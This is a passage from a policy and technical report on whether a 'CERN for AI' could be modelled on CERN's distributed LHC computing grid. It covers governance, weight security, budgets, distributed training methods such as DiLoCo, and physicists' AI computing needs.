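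CFG relies on managers instead. The leadership would divide the computing among perhaps three to ten research programmes, and Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least a quarter of the resources for basic research on making AI reliable and understandable. Member states would keep ultimate control through a board. This arrangement could settle disputes faster than the grid's committees do, but states would have to give up direct control of the machines, which the grid does not require.

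### Could members share the results?

CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, and discoveries such as the Higgs boson have little commercial value. This makes it easier for computing centres to trust each other. Campana and colleagues describe the grid as working within "a trust framework that transcends site and national boundaries".

An advanced AI model can be worth billions, and anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without paying for the training. In an essay on the case for a CERN for AI, Chatham House warns that an international body that tested companies' models might need to copy them, which could harm the companies' business and spread the models before anyone had tested them properly.

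CFG proposes two levels of security. Most research would be open, with protection against amateurs and opportunists. Sensitive work would be protected against organised criminals and many state-backed attacks, and only selected staff could access the model weights. Governments would have to meet strict security standards to see this work. These precautions are easier to enforce on five campuses than at 160 centres, since every extra site gives attackers another way in.

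Abecassis and colleagues point to federated learning, in which each centre trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, is working on this with the University of Bristol. The method keeps a country's data within its borders, but it does little to protect the model, because each centre normally needs a copy of it for training.

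Under these proposals, participants would share the profits from models that could not themselves be shared. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, suggest a shareholder system that pays dividends from commercial models. The Blueprint's licences could work in a similar way. Airbus, which Abecassis and colleagues also cite, is a better precedent for profit-sharing than the grid.

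Openness is more realistic for work with less commercial or military value. Scientific models, public datasets and much safety research could go in CFG's open tier, and a federation could share them without every centre having to guard valuable secrets.

### Would steady budgets be enough?

The grid's capacity has grown by about 15 per cent a year on flat budgets. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If both rates lasted for five years, the computing power sold per quarter would grow about 98-fold, while the grid's capacity would double.

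These figures measure slightly different things. The grid's rate is the growth that constant spending buys, while Epoch AI's includes a rapid rise in spending as well as better chips. Epoch AI's figure also counts only newly sold chips, although the total in use would eventually grow at about the same rate if sales kept rising steadily.

Governments could also spend more. If a fixed sum bought only 15 per cent more computing each year, they would have to raise spending about 2.2-fold every year to match Epoch AI's rate. AI chips have probably improved faster than this, so the necessary increase would be smaller, but a flat budget would still fall far behind. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to almost $21 billion in 2028, though they warn that such estimates are unreliable.

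The grid's timetable would also be a handicap, because capacity arrives about a year after it is requested. At Epoch AI's growth rate, chip sales would increase 2.5-fold in that time. CFG chose the figure of 200,000 processors to compete with the leading companies in 2026. If the companies' computing grew as fast as chip sales, CFG would need about six times as many processors to hold the same position in 2028.

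Falling behind may also do more harm in AI than in physics. When Spain's contribution to the grid fell, the experiments lost only a little capacity. Juijn and colleagues expect most customers to choose the best AI models, so a project with half the money might earn much less than half the return. This guess about the market is plausible, but the numbers in their graph are only illustrative.

CFG's request is for more than €10 billion a year, about three-quarters of the average yearly budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. That is more than 100 times the grid's yearly cost, even if the true cost is three times the rough estimate based on Spain's spending. Juijn and colleagues accept that the EU could not realistically take this from its existing budget. They suggest joint borrowing, as in the pandemic, or a mixture of public and private money.

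Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership need not match American spending. They would rely on new methods, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, whose models came close to the leading ones at lower cost. But richer developers can copy a cheaper method and run it on more chips. Steady budgets are better suited to a public service for universities and small companies, which could be useful without one of the world's largest clusters.

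## Why training a large model does not divide as LHC data does

The argument from the grid assumes that distant sites can divide the work. This is mostly false for ordinary training of a large model, because the sites would have to exchange huge updates every few seconds. Newer methods need far fewer exchanges, and several groups have used them to train models over the internet, though on a much smaller scale than the leading developers use. Much other AI work divides almost as well as LHC data.

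### One step of ordinary training

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them a little at a time. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. If several sites share the work, each holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then average the changes they have calculated and apply the average to every copy. No site can start the next step until this process, called synchronisation, is finished.

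Unlike LHC collisions, training steps have to run in order, because each one starts from the parameters that the previous step produced.

The usual way to combine the changes is to pass them around a ring. Each of K sites cuts its update into K pieces and sends them on piece by piece. In the first K − 1 rounds, the sites add up the pieces, and in the next K − 1 rounds they pass the totals around. If the whole update has size S and each link has speed B, the exchange takes roughly

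2(K − 1)/K × S/B.

Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, over a link of 100 gigabits per second. At each step they exchange an update of 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, which takes 16 seconds. If computing the step takes 5 seconds and the chips then wait for the exchange to finish, they work for 5 seconds out of every 21, or 24 per cent of the time. Sending parts of the update while the chips are still computing would raise this to at most 31 per cent, because the link would still need 16 seconds per step.

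Adding sites makes this worse. Ten sites of the same size would compute the same batch in one second, but the exchange would take almost 29 seconds, so each step would be slower than with two sites. The sites could use bigger batches, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* warns of "harsh diminishing returns" beyond a certain size.

The grid job described earlier reads two gigabytes and then runs for 11 hours. In this example, each site sends a hundred times that much data for every five seconds of computing.

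### Slow sites and failures

Synchronised sites also have to wait for the slowest one. When ATLAS reprocessed its data in 2010, one centre took four times as long as another. If those two centres had trained a model together, with equal shares of each batch, the faster one would have been idle three-quarters of the time. Giving the slower centre less data would help, but only if its speed were predictable.

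Failures also disrupt training more than they disrupt LHC data processing. The grid's Tier-2 centres promise to be available 95 per cent of the time. If ten of them trained a model together and failed independently, all ten would be working at once only about 60 per cent of the time. On the grid, a failed job can run again later while the others carry on.

Large clusters have the same problem inside a single building. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated clusters in which each chip failed once a year on average. With 150,000 chips, one would fail about every three and a half minutes. Ordinary training spent 72 per cent of its time on useful work, or 88 per cent if the software could drop the failed chips and continue. With 1.2 million chips, these figures fell to 27 and 58 per cent.

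### Training with fewer exchanges

The best reply to all this is that sites need not synchronise at every step. In 2023, Google researchers published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, say 100.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives the total change from its 100 steps.
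4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser applies the average to the starting parameters. It uses momentum, meaning that it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds.
6. Every site loads the result and begins again.

The outer optimiser is important because simply averaging the copies gives a noticeably worse model.

In the example with two sites, 100 steps take 500 seconds and the exchange still takes 16 seconds, so the chips now work about 97 per cent of the time. Even over a link ten times slower, they would work 76 per cent of the time.

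The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports the perplexity of a small language model trained on two machines. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It was 34.1 with an exchange at every step, 35.4 with one every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512, while the data sent fell from about 200,000 gigabytes to 94 and then 24. With four machines, however, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better model than exchanging every step, so less frequent exchange does not always make the model worse.

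Training seems to become less efficient as it is spread across more sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. Extending this trend, it calculates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. By the same reasoning, a run across the grid's 160 or so sites would need about 2.7 times as much. This is a rough extrapolation, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is more optimistic, citing experiments in which DiLoCo sometimes beat ordinary training and worked better as models grew.

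The original method also makes every site wait for the others at each exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* calls this step "bandwidth-heavy and brittle" and proposes letting the copies agree only approximately. Google's solution is to keep training while sending the model in fragments through a central synchroniser that doesn't wait for every site.

Douillard and colleagues tested this on eight groups of chips of two different types, where the slowest group was at least 18 per cent slower than the fastest. When every group waited for the others, the system did useful work 84 per cent of the time. Without waiting, that figure rose to 100 per cent, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Giving late groups a short grace period brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving chips idle. In the simulation with 1.2 million failing chips, using eight independent groups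 raised useful work from 58 to 88 per cent.

### The largest runs across distant sites

In an early test of DiLoCo at scale, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in 2024. It used up to 14 machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised for 8.3 minutes, so they were computing 82 per cent of the time.

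*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The paper's measurements assumed ordinary internet links, with 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads.

The participants synchronised every 30 steps and compressed their updates more than 146-fold, mainly by sending only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values. Each site kept the rest and added it to later updates. Twenty minutes of computing needed 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time.

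Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6 per cent against 84.3. These are good results for such slow links, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. Lidin and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in the training data make the comparison imperfect.

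Anyone with suitable chips could join, so the organisers had to guard against bad contributions. They tested whether each update in a sample improved the model, and they limited the influence of unusually large updates. Countries that pooled their computing would know who their partners were, so they might need fewer of these checks.

Google has also moved beyond simulations. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have been. In Google's tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, against 64.4 for ordinary training. But one company owned all the chips and ran all the software, which is much easier than coordinating several countries' computing centres.

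All these runs are small compared with those of the leading developers. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token.

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, is a useful comparison because it too depends on outside help. The family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive donated the computing for Marin's latest model, which has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the end date for the main phase of training. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) puts the planned total at 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, on 11 racks of 72 chips.

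| Run | Machines | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 sites on the internet | 6 × 10²² | about 8,000 times as many |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 participants on the internet | 5 × 10²³ | about 1,000 times as many |
| Marin 535B | 11 racks of donated chips | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | about 190 times as many |

The gap has been closing. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing used in internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen by 2030, because it expects the projects to run short of chips before they reach technical limits.

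Governments have more chips than volunteers do. The 79,000 H100 equivalents counted in the G7 countries outside the US in October 2025 could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 30 per cent of their top speed. This is 40 per cent of the estimate for training Grok 4, but the owners would have to stop all other work on the chips during that time.

### A few campuses on private fibre

Large companies can link their data centres with dedicated fibre and synchronise at every training step, without using DiLoCo. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

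Epoch AI estimated what it would take to train a model across 23 sites in the eastern US, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and using 10 gigawatts of power in total. A signal would take only 24 milliseconds to cross the network. Synchronising a model with 72 trillion parameters in under a quarter of a second would require each link to carry 6 petabits per second, about 2,000 times the combined capacity of CERN's links to the Tier-1 centres. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

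This weakens CFG's technical objection to spreading the machines out. CFG's one to five campuses could train a model together if they had enough fibre between them, and a few more sites would not necessarily ruin the project. But the smallest site in Epoch AI's example would have 300 megawatts of power, while the processors that CMS expects to need for the High-Luminosity LHC would draw 5 megawatts.

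Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single site whenever they can get enough power there. Using several sites requires more permits and more complicated software, and new training methods might require faster communication than the links between sites could provide. Governments might accept these drawbacks to have a campus at home, but they would still have to build a few very large campuses instead of many small centres.

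### AI work that suits a grid

Like LHC data processing, many AI tasks consist of separate jobs. Testing a model on 10,000 questions is easy to divide because the model can answer each question independently. Developers can also clean and filter documents at many sites and combine the results. In a parameter search, they train many small models with different settings and keep the best, so each site can train some of the models. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular language or subject, often fits on one machine.

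Inference, or running a trained model, also divides well across sites if each has enough memory for the model. The grid's queues would suit work that can wait until tomorrow, such as translating an archive, but not a chatbot, which has to reply right away.

Reinforcement learning is the most promising case because it is a large part of how developers now train their best models. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Different sites can generate the attempts independently, using copies of the model a few training steps out of date. Only updating the model requires a tightly connected cluster.

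Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines took part, and those generating attempts did four times as much computing as those training the model. A site with a 10-gigabit connection could download each new version, at 2 bytes per parameter, in under a minute. Although Prime Intellect specialises in distributed training, it later trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a central cluster.

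The LHC grid could do only some of this work today, because most of its machines have ordinary processors, which are fine for preparing data but slow for running large models. A grid for AI would need GPUs at many of its centres.

### What physicists need and what they have built

Physicists already use AI for jobs of this kind. Caron, Ipp and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers in the second half of 2024 for *Strategic White Paper on AI Infrastructure for Particle, Nuclear, and Astroparticle Physics* and received 137 responses, mostly from Europe. Most respondents' AI applications ran on a single GPU or on one machine with up to eight. About 15 per cent needed several such machines at once.

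Yet 76 per cent of respondents said that a large distributed GPU facility would significantly benefit their research. Caron and colleagues took this as a sign that the field needs "more centralized and accessible computing resources", but the respondents may simply have wanted more GPUs, not necessarily a grid. They also expected their needs to grow, with about three-quarters predicting large-scale use of AI in their fields within five years.

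The white paper leaves open whether to build one central facility or expand many existing ones. A central facility would keep its GPUs busier and could handle occasional very large jobs, such as training a general model for physics. But users would compete for time on it, moving data there would be expensive, and countries would have to agree on how to run it. Expanding existing centres would let institutions keep control of their machines, but could lead to duplicated spending and incompatible systems. Caron and colleagues recommend that research groups and funding agencies work out detailed plans for both.

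Italy's nuclear physics institute, INFN, has built a small system that combines the two. *The AI_INFN Platform* (Anderlini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2025) describes four servers in Bologna with 20 GPUs between them, serving 78 registered users and 20 research projects. The software can divide some of the GPUs among as many as seven people. It runs longer jobs at night and at weekends, and removes them if someone needs the hardware for interactive work.

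When these servers are full, the platform can send jobs elsewhere. Anderlini and colleagues successfully tested this across four sites, using resources that included INFN's Tier-1 centre for the LHC and the Leonardo supercomputer. They seem to have distributed separate jobs rather than split the training of a single model across sites. EGI's planned "AI-ready" federation would probably work similarly.

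The federated learning that GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on is closer to DiLoCo. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that DiLoCo still works well when the sites' data differ, as different countries' data probably would.

CERN's partnership with Mistral may provide a bigger test for physics. On 15 October 2026, CERN announced that the two had signed a statement of intent to develop a "Large Physics Model", trained on billions of simulated proton collisions. The model would reconstruct collisions and identify particles, tasks that now require a chain of specialised programs. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reported that the partners had disclosed no timeline or budget.

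CERN did not say which machines would train the model. The grid's Tier-2 centres already produce large numbers of simulated collisions, so they could supply the training data, but the training itself will probably run on a single GPU cluster. Caron, who helped lead the white paper, called in a Dublin speech that week for Europe to invest quickly and heavily in its own AI infrastructure, according to Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*.
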